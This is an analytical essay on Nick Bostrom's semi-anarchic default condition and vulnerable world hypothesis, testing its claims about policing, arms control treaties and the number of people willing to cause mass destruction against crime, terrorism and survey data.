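# The semi-anarchic default condition and whether advanced AI would end it

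## What is the semi-anarchic default condition?

The semi-anarchic default condition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the present world order, viewed in terms of its ability to prevent disasters that people cause. His 2019 paper in *Global Policy*, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, defines it as a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom worries that civilization may survive in such a world only while mass destruction remains difficult.

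To show why, he imagines a different history of nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Scientists would keep rediscovering the method, and nobody could rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. A few people would use it to destroy cities, even though nearly everyone wanted the destruction to stop.

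### The three features

Bostrom defines the condition by three features. He sets high standards, and a country with little crime and many treaties can still fall far short of them.

*Limited capacity for preventive policing.* Preventive policing means detecting and stopping an act before it happens. States lack surveillance and interception good enough to make it "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group on their territory to carry out illegal acts, especially acts that more than 99 per cent of the population very strongly opposes. Even a police force that prevented nine murders in ten would not meet this standard.

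*Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect what they share, such as the atmosphere. A reliable system would have to secure cooperation even when vital national security interests are at stake or a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or never sign it. A world government might achieve this, but other arrangements could too.

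*Diverse motivations.* A large population of actors, both people and states, has the usual human range of motives. Many care a good deal about their own money, power, status, comfort and convenience. Some, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. How many there are is a hard empirical question, but the definition requires only that some exist.

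Because the definition refers to capacity rather than use, a state that built a complete surveillance system but left it mostly switched off would, on Bostrom's account, already have left the condition in one dimension. As Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the definition is also largely negative: for policing and governance, it names what a civilization lacks. Very different worlds could therefore count as having left the condition, and they need not be good ones. A federation of democracies with a strong inspectorate might qualify, as might a planet under one dominant superpower. Bostrom explicitly accepts the second possibility, since his argument doesn't require the power that prevents catastrophe to be fully legitimate.

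### Anarchy at the top and at the bottom

Scholars of international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another, already use "anarchy" as a technical term. *Anarchy in International Relations* (Lechner, 2017) distinguishes three meanings: the lack of a common superior, chaos or disorder, and a horizontal relation between nominally equal sovereign states. A specialist would still call it anarchy if states traded, signed treaties and mostly kept the peace with no one above them to enforce anything, because chaos is not the sense that matters most to the field.

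Bostrom's concept differs in two ways. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree, hence "semi-anarchic", and tries to stay fairly neutral between the discipline's rival schools. More importantly, he extends it to individuals and small groups. Even highly functional states do not prevent every murder. These failures do not threaten civilization today, but the same failure rate would end it if every murderer had a weapon that could destroy a city.

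The main theories of international anarchy rest, as Lechner observes, on Thomas Hobbes's account of a "state of nature", a life without any common power. Hobbes had people escape that state by setting up a sovereign, which leaves anarchy only among the sovereigns themselves. Bostrom argues that the escape was never complete. In *The assumption of anarchy in international relations theory* (2017), a reprint of a 1991 article, Helen Milner also questions whether a sharp line between domestic and international politics is valid or useful, and suggests studying anarchy together with interdependence. The semi-anarchic default condition fits that criticism rather well, since it applies a similar test within states and between them, namely whether anyone can reliably stop an act that would ruin everybody.

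### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The condition matters because of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines.

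Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or anything equally bad. The First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War together killed less than half that share of the population. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

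Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction. He chose a lower threshold because he wants to know whether staying in the condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. He argues that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

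The hypothesis gives no date and does not imply doom, because the "unless" clause states how civilization could avoid it, and because a vulnerability can close again once somebody finds an affordable defence. It is also very hard to test. Nielsen notes that inventing a cheap world-ending device would refute the opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but even that would not show that such a discovery had been near-inevitable.

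In *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of transformative technology, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not put humanity at risk of extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, in Nielsen's judgement, bioengineering had brought world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The degree of vulnerability depends on institutions as well as technology. Bostrom's word "sufficiently" leaves room for this reading, which is more useful for policy because a government can act on evidence that the world is growing more vulnerable long before anyone could establish that the urn holds a black ball.

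### Four types of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the model case. The risk is roughly the product of the number of people able to mount an attack, the fraction of them who would, and the damage each attack does. A large value for one factor can make up for a small value for another.

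Bostrom illustrates the trade-off with a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they produce only one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. If they produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. With easy nukes, by contrast, no single bomber could ruin civilization, but hundreds could, even if they did not know of one another.

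In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors are already able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, notably missiles on submarines, so neither side had much to gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear blast could have destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody could have detected a missile launch, the side that struck first would have destroyed the other and survived relatively unscathed. Mutual fear alone could then have started a war. Bostrom also includes gambles in this type. For instance, the leading developer in a race to build superintelligent AI might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

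In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people or firms each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, so no powerful actor is needed. In Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might induce half the world's population to take part.

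Type-1 disasters come from people with very unusual motives who obtain widely available means of destruction. A world without fanatics would avoid them but would still face safe first strikes and runaway emissions, which ordinary self-interest and fear are enough to produce.

Bostrom adds a Type-0 vulnerability for accidents, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. In these cases, even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

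The types call for different remedies:

| Type | Preventive policing | Global governance | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Essential, because someone must stop each attacker beforehand | Needed where some states will not police | Policing, often both |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Little direct help, and possibly harmful | Essential | Governance |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Seldom needed, since penalties afterwards usually suffice | Essential where states free-ride | Governance, sometimes both |
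| Type-0 (accident) | No direct help | Little direct help, since coordinated actors would have made the same mistake | Neither |

Some of these entries need qualifying. Policing might help indirectly against a safe first strike by making arms treaties easier to verify. But Bostrom thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would make war between states worse, as the modern state's powers of taxation, conscription and propaganda did in the past. The Type-1 case that calls for both remedies is the pathogen that kills billions, because one country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps for good constitutional reasons, would leave every other country exposed. An accident can also turn into a coordination problem, because if a cautious laboratory spots the hidden danger and stops, somebody still has to keep less cautious laboratories from continuing.

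### Four ways to stabilize the world

Stabilization means changing the world order enough that a vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. Bostrom derives the options from the hypothesis, which predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the three features persist. The options are to restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks only policing and governance offer general protection, which does not depend on correctly guessing which black ball comes next.

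Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending inventive activity nearly everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and, if it succeeded, a catastrophe in itself, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He would instead discourage work on particular dangerous technologies, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make weapons material easier to produce, and speed up protective work such as monitoring disease outbreaks. The aim of this policy, called differential technological development, is to build defences before the weapons they counter. It gains time but does not solve cases in which destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances, and much of Bostrom's argument depends on how common such cases are.

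Changing people's motives looks like a weak defence against Type-1 threats, because even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many such people it would take for a future technology to cause a catastrophe. One, ten, a hundred, a thousand or more might each be about equally likely. Halving their number is a shift of only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the uncertainty spans three steps, that removes about 10 per cent of the dangerous cases, and if it spans six, about 5 per cent. Bostrom estimates a cut in risk of 5 or 10 per cent.

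Changing people's motives is more promising where few actors matter. A safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. The prospects are poor for Type-2b vulnerabilities. If people became altruistic enough to resist a gain of 2 per cent of income instead of 1 per cent, that would avert disaster only for technologies whose private benefit falls between 1 and 2 per cent.

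That leaves the two governance gaps. For policing, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI interprets the feed. Internationally, he wants institutions that can prevent great-power wars, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and manage the worst commons problems. He argues that the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. The protection would still have limits, because intercepting an attack depends on how long it takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from innocent behaviour.

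### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom is more guarded than some summaries of his paper, which turn it into a plea for mass surveillance and world government. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a Gulan Media interview, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he was asked whether the world is already vulnerable. He said AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from that stage. He found information systems harder to judge, since a slow corruption of public debate might not show until it was far advanced.

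Bostrom claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and governance, whose weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, including the danger of oppression, and warns readers not to take this silence as a sign that the objections are weak. The reason supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states that would be devastating if left unresolved. It does not support policing opinions or minor offences, or creating a world body with a say in everything. Bostrom suggests that one might start with partial measures, such as closer tracking of materials and equipment in biotechnology.

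In Bostrom's argument, AI does the watching in the imagined Panopticon, but it is also one of the technologies, along with biological weapons and drone swarms, that might one day give states a reason to strike first. The advanced AI relevant to ending the condition is AI that can do most skilled mental work, including monitoring, negotiation and research, at least as well as human experts. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. AI that meets the lower bar would still matter for policing, which is limited partly by a shortage of people to watch the footage. Global governance is less obviously limited by a shortage of labour, since a state with any number of brilliant negotiators may still have good reasons to cheat.

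## How well does it describe the world today?

No state meets Bostrom's standard for policing, which is near-perfect prevention. The record on global governance is more mixed, because states have solved some hard problems together and failed to solve others.

### Policing

The United States had about 14,000 murders in 2025, or 4.1 per 100,000 people. The rate was the same in 1955 and 1956 and has never been lower since national estimates began in 1936, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Police cleared 47.4 per cent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 per cent of reported property crimes. A crime counts as cleared when police arrest someone or identify an offender they cannot arrest, for instance because the offender has died. American police have solved between half and two thirds of murders in recent years, while police in Germany and Japan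 solve more than nine in ten.

Even the German and Japanese figures are weak evidence of prevention, since every solved murder is one that the police failed to stop. A high clearance rate deters people who fear prison, but not someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't mind being caught.

Terrorism offers a better test, because European governments count the plots they stop as well as the attacks they fail to stop. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency, Europol, records 45 terrorist attacks, including plots, in ten member states in 2025. Attackers completed 22 of these, the authorities foiled 20, and three failed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU*. One of the foiled plots was a plan to bomb a mosque in Ireland. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and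 Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) records 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 were completed, 19 were foiled and five failed.

The authorities therefore stopped about a third of the known attacks in 2024 and 44 per cent in 2025. These shares are rough because nobody can count abandoned plots, and some of the 486 terrorism arrests in 2025 may have ended plans too early for them to be listed as foiled attacks. Member states also classify terrorism under their own laws. Still, with 22 completed attacks in a year, terrorism was far from "virtually impossible", even in a region with well-funded police and close cross-border cooperation.

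How much the police can see of a plot depends heavily on where it takes shape. European authorities assessed nearly 82,000 pieces of online content for terrorism in 2025 and referred about 61,000 to the companies hosting them. But Europol found that when users progressed to openly terrorist material, they usually moved from mainstream platforms to more private and secure ones, so the authorities tend to lose sight of people just as they become more dangerous. Most attacks and plots involved one person or a small self-started group using fairly simple methods, so there were few accomplices to inform on them and few purchases for the police to notice.

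In most democracies the police need a warrant to search a home, so the state mostly can't look inside until it suspects somebody. In one of Europol's cases, Italian police arrested a 16-year-old in October 2025 after a search turned up knives, axes and drawings of swastikas. He also ran a messaging channel that encouraged violence against Jews and foreigners. Someone who made the same preparations and told nobody would have been much harder to find.

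Private laboratories are a harder problem because the same equipment can be used for medicine or weapons. Governments license work on certain dangerous pathogens and inspect some sites, but no country continuously watches what every scientist does in the laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in its own facilities and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, before the police had acted against it.

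### Agreements between states

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making, stockpiling or using biological weapons. It has no inspection system. As UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explained in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), each member has had to rely on its own resources to judge whether the others comply. In practice this favours countries with good intelligence services. The convention's whole budget in 2023 was 2.1 million dollars, enough for meetings and a support unit of four people. The organization that oversees the ban on chemical weapons spent more than 32 million dollars on verification and inspections in 2022. States have accepted international inspectors for chemical weapons but refused them for biological weapons, which could kill far more people.

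Talks on biological inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group. By August 2026 the group had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to Richard Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). But the draft's passages on verification deal with what future discussions of the subject might cover, and would not establish any inspections.

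Even this may fail. In August, when the members had five negotiating days left, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, describes one of the remaining disputes. Some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful use, and others want to keep their right to restrict transfers that might help a weapons programme.

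When the last session opened on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention had helped prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). He may be right, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to the treaty and how much to the difficulty of making and using biological weapons.

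Nuclear arms control has weakened. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each. When it expired on 5 February 2026, more than 50 years of limits on the two largest arsenals ended (Africanews, 2026). Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. The United States let the treaty lapse without replying (Liang, 2026). It wanted a new agreement that included China, which has never accepted limits on its strategic nuclear weapons (NTI).

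Negotiators from both countries agreed that week that new talks should start quickly. Ten months later, none had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a declaration promising a "dialogue" on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association is unimpressed because the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 that has produced no tangible arms control.

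The end of the treaty did not immediately lead to a rush to deploy more warheads. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told lawmakers in February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, and that he expected the Americans to observe them for the foreseeable future, PBS reported. So some restraint survived without a binding agreement. It is fragile, though, because the treaty's information exchanges and regular channel for complaints ended with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that a US compliance report found Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, even while the treaty was in force. Without shared data, it is harder to tell a small breach from the start of a large one.

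Climate change is a slower failure of global cooperation. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that efforts to cut emissions had achieved little on a global scale, and cited typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5 degrees Celsius of warming this century without significant action. His figures are dated because he relied on research from 2014, before the Paris Agreement of 2015. The agreement brought nearly every state into one system, but each state sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so states still have an incentive to free-ride.

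The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best counterexample. It required states to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the main chemicals has almost ended. The negotiators made joining more attractive than staying out by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and creating a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. The availability of substitutes and the fairly small number of companies making the chemicals also helped. The treaty is a real achievement of global governance, but it doesn't show that states can cooperate when cheating remains very attractive, which is the test in Bostrom's definition.

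The spread of nuclear weapons comes closer to his test, because a bomb offers a state obvious security benefits. Yet Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states in 2019, more than 70 years after Hiroshima, and no non-state group was believed ever to have possessed a bomb. He attributes this partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts. Much of the rest is due to the difficulty of producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Inspectors can also count these materials, so a technology that needed no rare material would be harder to monitor.

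### Does informal order already suffice?

Someone could accept all these failures and still find the term "semi-anarchic" misleading. American police clear fewer than half of reported violent crimes, yet only about 4 in every 100,000 people there were murdered in 2025. Fear of arrest can't fully explain this. Most people don't want to kill anyone, and families, neighbours and colleagues restrain many of those who might. States have similar reasons for restraint. They trade with one another, they care about their reputations, and the nuclear powers know that an attack would bring retaliation.

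Many would-be mass killers are also not very competent. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Both had money, members and several years, but neither managed to cause mass destruction with either kind of weapon. If the people most willing to destroy civilization are usually among the least able to do so, the world has a protection that the three features do not include.

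The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable at all. People in the technology industry often warned that guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computer hacking were enabling smaller groups to do more damage, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person acting alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

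Hanson also cites rough calculations by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who plotted a historical index of how lethal weapons are. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but relative to cost, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. One reader objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, citing poorly guarded warheads after the Soviet collapse. That is a fair point about cost per death, although a thief would still need to get a stolen warhead to work.

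Hanson also suspects that planning around unlikely catastrophes makes bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard or extreme cases make bad law. One can imagine extreme scenarios in which weak governance destroys civilization and others in which strong governance does, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom set aside the drawbacks of strong governance partly because they were already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of strong governance should look equally hard for new dangers. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the policy world's response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. He would still like to make improving governance a priority, so that the world can get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

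Bostrom's paper answers the claim that informal order is enough. Norms, trade and the threat of punishment work on people and states with ordinary motives. But he argues that once a technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate even if every attacker is certain to be caught, because some attackers will not care. Even if these restraints worked on all but one American in a million, about 340 people would remain unrestrained, and in the easy nukes scenario a few hundred bombers are enough. Nor can we rely on attackers being incompetent, since "easy" means that an incompetent person can succeed.

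I think this answer works against the informal-order objection, but only for Type-1 vulnerabilities, and it leaves Hanson's doubt about trends mostly untouched.

One would expect a flat record so far both in a safe world and in one that has not yet made the dangerous discovery. The record does count against the claim that the danger has been rising for decades. Nielsen's judgement about bioengineering concerns what smaller actors could do, while the attackers Europol reported on for 2025 still mostly used simple methods.

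The argument has to take a different form for relations between states, because governments usually do respond to incentives. Bostrom relies on the example of the Cold War. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and he estimates that getting rid of all or most of the weapons would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An optimist might say that governments would have taken a greater danger more seriously, but Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

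The example is less clear-cut than he makes it. Many governments kept their weapons because they believed deterrence was preventing a war, so not all of them saw disarmament as the cooperative solution. His point about time is stronger. States can take decades to negotiate an agreement and set up the institutions to run it, while a new weapon might leave them only months to act. The biological weapons talks were deadlocked for 21 years before verification returned to the agenda.

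### How far each feature holds

Preventive policing is limited in every country. None meets Bostrom's standard, and none would meet a much lower one. Technology is eroding this feature of the semi-anarchic default condition faster than the others. Bostrom thought states' ability to monitor their own citizens was growing faster and more steadily than global governance, though he was less sure about the online world because of encryption. He thought a state that made full use of 2019 technology could already stop a considerable share of Type-1 threats. If so, law and public opinion limit surveillance in many countries at least as much as technical difficulty does.

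Global governance is most clearly limited where national security is at stake. States have cooperated much more successfully where they could make cooperation cheap, as with the ozone layer, or where a weapon depended on scarce materials. The world moved deeper into the semi-anarchic condition on nuclear arms in 2026. If the biological weapons talks succeed, they would move it slightly the other way, but members would still have to negotiate any inspections afterwards.

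Diverse motivations is the easiest feature to confirm, because it only requires that some people belong to the apocalyptic residual. Europol describes a growing scene of "nihilistic" extremists, some of whom want violence for its own sake while others hope to hasten the collapse of society. Few of them have tried anything on the scale Bostrom fears, and welcoming chaos online is weak evidence of what a person would do with a pathogen or a bomb.

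## How many people would cause mass destruction if they could?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. He has no data to support the figure. He argues that people vary so much in character and circumstances that some small fraction will choose almost any given act, however reckless, immoral or self-defeating.

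He lists several motives for destroying a city: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge for a perceived injustice, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and curiosity about what would happen. He sees many of the same motives in criminal hackers, some of whom have shut down a city's services for ransom. But he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

Many of these people, such as extortionists who want money, would not want civilization to end. Whether someone belongs to the residual depends on what they would do, and that depends on the weapon. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a man who would bomb one city he hates would count, because a few hundred people like him would be enough to devastate civilization. If the weapon were a pathogen that kills billions, the only people who would count are those willing to kill billions and those too deluded to see what it would do.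 That group is surely much smaller, so no single estimate of the residual's size fits every weapon.

The number of people who would cause mass destruction can also change over time. Bostrom expects more people to think of an attack once somebody has carried one out. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule and totalitarian ideologies create a significant part of this group by teaching some people to despise human life and embittering others. His main illustration is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. Because this example is fictional, his proposal is still a hypothesis, but if it is true, harsh surveillance might produce some of the attackers it was meant to catch.

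### The arithmetic

Not everyone who wants to cause mass destruction would try, and many who try will fail. Let N be the world's population, m the share who would make an attempt if they had the means, a the share of those people who have the means, and s the probability that each attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes is N × m × a × s. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is about e^(−N × m × a × s).

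Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies that 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people would be willing to cause mass destruction. If all of them are able to try, each tries once, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the expected number of successes is 8.2 and the chance of none is about 0.03 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of none, the expected number has to fall to about 0.01, which requires a success rate below about one in 800,000.

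This demanding standard applies when a single successful attack is enough, as with the pathogen. With easy nukes, prevention could fail more often. If it took about 300 bombs to bring civilization down, stopping 97 per cent of the 8,200 bombers would keep the expected number of bombings below 300. European authorities foil fewer than half of the terrorist attacks they know of, which is far short of even that rate.

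The 0.03 per cent figure also leaves out uncertainty about the inputs. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that practically nobody would release such a pathogen, the chance that no attack succeeds is a little over 10 per cent. Attempts may not be independent either, since a good defence could stop thousands of similar attacks and a successful attack could inspire imitators.

Time makes a bigger difference. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same kind of formula, in which E people control a means of ending civilization and each has a probability P of using it in a given year. He assumes that the first use always works. Civilization then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. To estimate E for some future genetic technique, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published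 at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of 180,000 people a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization, and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. If an attack also needed a lot of money, so that only 2,755 people or organizations could mount one, the median would be 251 years.

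These numbers look much worse than Bostrom's one in a million would suggest, because his figure is the share of people who belong to the residual, while Sotos's is a yearly chance for each person. If one geneticist in a million belongs to the residual, a group of 180,000 has about an 84 per cent chance of containing no such person, and that chance stays the same over time unless people join the field or change their minds. If instead any geneticist might break down in any year, the risk grows every year. Real people probably fall between the two, since most will never do such a thing but a few become dangerous during their lives.

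Sotos built on an earlier model by Cooper, which assumed ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper's civilizations lasted 8,000 years on average, but he counted a civilization as surviving until fewer than 4,000 people were left.

### What people have tried to do

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that sought mass destruction and had trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming Armageddon, and its members included graduates in chemistry and biology. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its Tokyo buildings, apparently using a harmless vaccine strain. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had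 roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, but only an inner circle knew about the weapons.

Al-Qaeda recruited a Malaysian trained in biology to work on anthrax in Afghanistan, but the American invasion of 2001 interrupted his work. Al-Qaeda's leaders were plainly willing to kill thousands, but it is much less certain that they would have released something that killed billions, including most Muslims. They wanted political victories, most of which would be worthless in a ruined world.

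These two groups show that m is above zero and that people with scientific training sometimes join in, but they don't show how large m is. Counts of mass murderers give a rough idea of how many people will kill strangers indiscriminately when the means are easy to get. Researchers have recorded roughly 200 public mass shootings in the United States since 1966 in which at least four people died. That comes to about 0.01 per million people a year, or roughly one person in a million over a lifetime. The match with Bostrom's figure is a coincidence. This rate could overstate m, because most of these killers had a grievance against a particular place or group and might have refused to kill a whole city. It could also be too low, since a gunman has to face his victims and expects to die, and some people who would shrink from that might release a pathogen from a distance.

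A few people have said they wanted everyone dead. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. According to the philosopher Phil Torres, who has studied such people, those who might destroy the world include members of apocalyptic sects, radical environmentalists, people who think ending all life would be a mercy because it would end suffering, and killers like Harris with private hatreds. This work establishes that the motive exists in several forms, but it doesn't show how common the motive is because it rests on individual cases.

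### What people tell surveys

Surveys appear to find far more people who want destruction. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) reports eight surveys of 10,921 people in the United States that measured the "need for chaos", a desire to destroy the established order and start again. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground", on a seven-point scale. Most disagreed. In a sample of 1,004 adults, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a minority agreed with many of the statements. Scores were highest among people who craved status and felt lonely or pushed aside.

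In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same statements to 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2018 and 2019. One statement, which comes close to Bostrom's concern, was that the respondent fantasizes about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. The researchers statistically grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. A "High Chaos" group, whose average answer to the disaster statement was about 6 out of 7, made up 3 per cent of the British sample, 5 per cent of the American, 8 per cent of the Australian and 10 per cent of the Canadian. Another 8 to 13 per cent were "Rebuilders", who wanted to tear down institutions but took little pleasure in destruction for its own sake.

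If everyone in the High Chaos group would act, m would be at least 30,000 in a million, but there are good reasons not to read the result that way. The statement is about a natural disaster, and enjoying the thought of one is very different from causing it. Agreement with each of the seven statements also counts towards a need for chaos, so someone who ticks "agree" every time, whatever the statement, is placed in the High Chaos group. Petersen and colleagues checked for this by adding two statements in favour of order, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. But careless answers remain a problem. Arceneaux and colleagues found that many people in a separate "Medium Chaos" group tended to choose the midpoint on other questions too, and that those in Britain and the United States tended to admit to not taking surveys seriously.

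In comments quoted by PsyPost (2022), the researchers said that a considerable fraction of the roughly 20 per cent who seek some chaos imagine rebuilding institutions without violence. Petersen and colleagues, less charitably, think the motive is mostly a wish for personal status, but the behaviour they studied was a willingness to share hostile political rumours. They call their reliance on self-reports "a clear limitation".

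Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 817 German speakers. The most common answer to each of the seven statements was the lowest possible. Scores had a correlation of 0.35 with stated willingness to support or take part in illegal and violent political action. So the scale picks up something relevant to violence, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in people's stated intentions, and people may not act on those intentions.

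An ordinary survey could not settle the matter. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a sample of 12,250 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. In Britain, Bostrom's figure would be correct if as few as one in 30,000 of the High Chaos group belonged to the residual, and researchers could not identify that person from questionnaire answers.

### Are the willing also able?

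A sceptic can grant that such people exist and still doubt that they pose much of a threat. Hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe, and the qualities that lead someone to want one, such as delusion, rage or isolation, make it hard to finish a long technical project in secret. Most skilled scientists have careers, families and colleagues, which give them reasons not to attempt mass destruction and people who might notice if they did.

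There are exceptions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Yet even this attack used a disease that does not spread from person to person.

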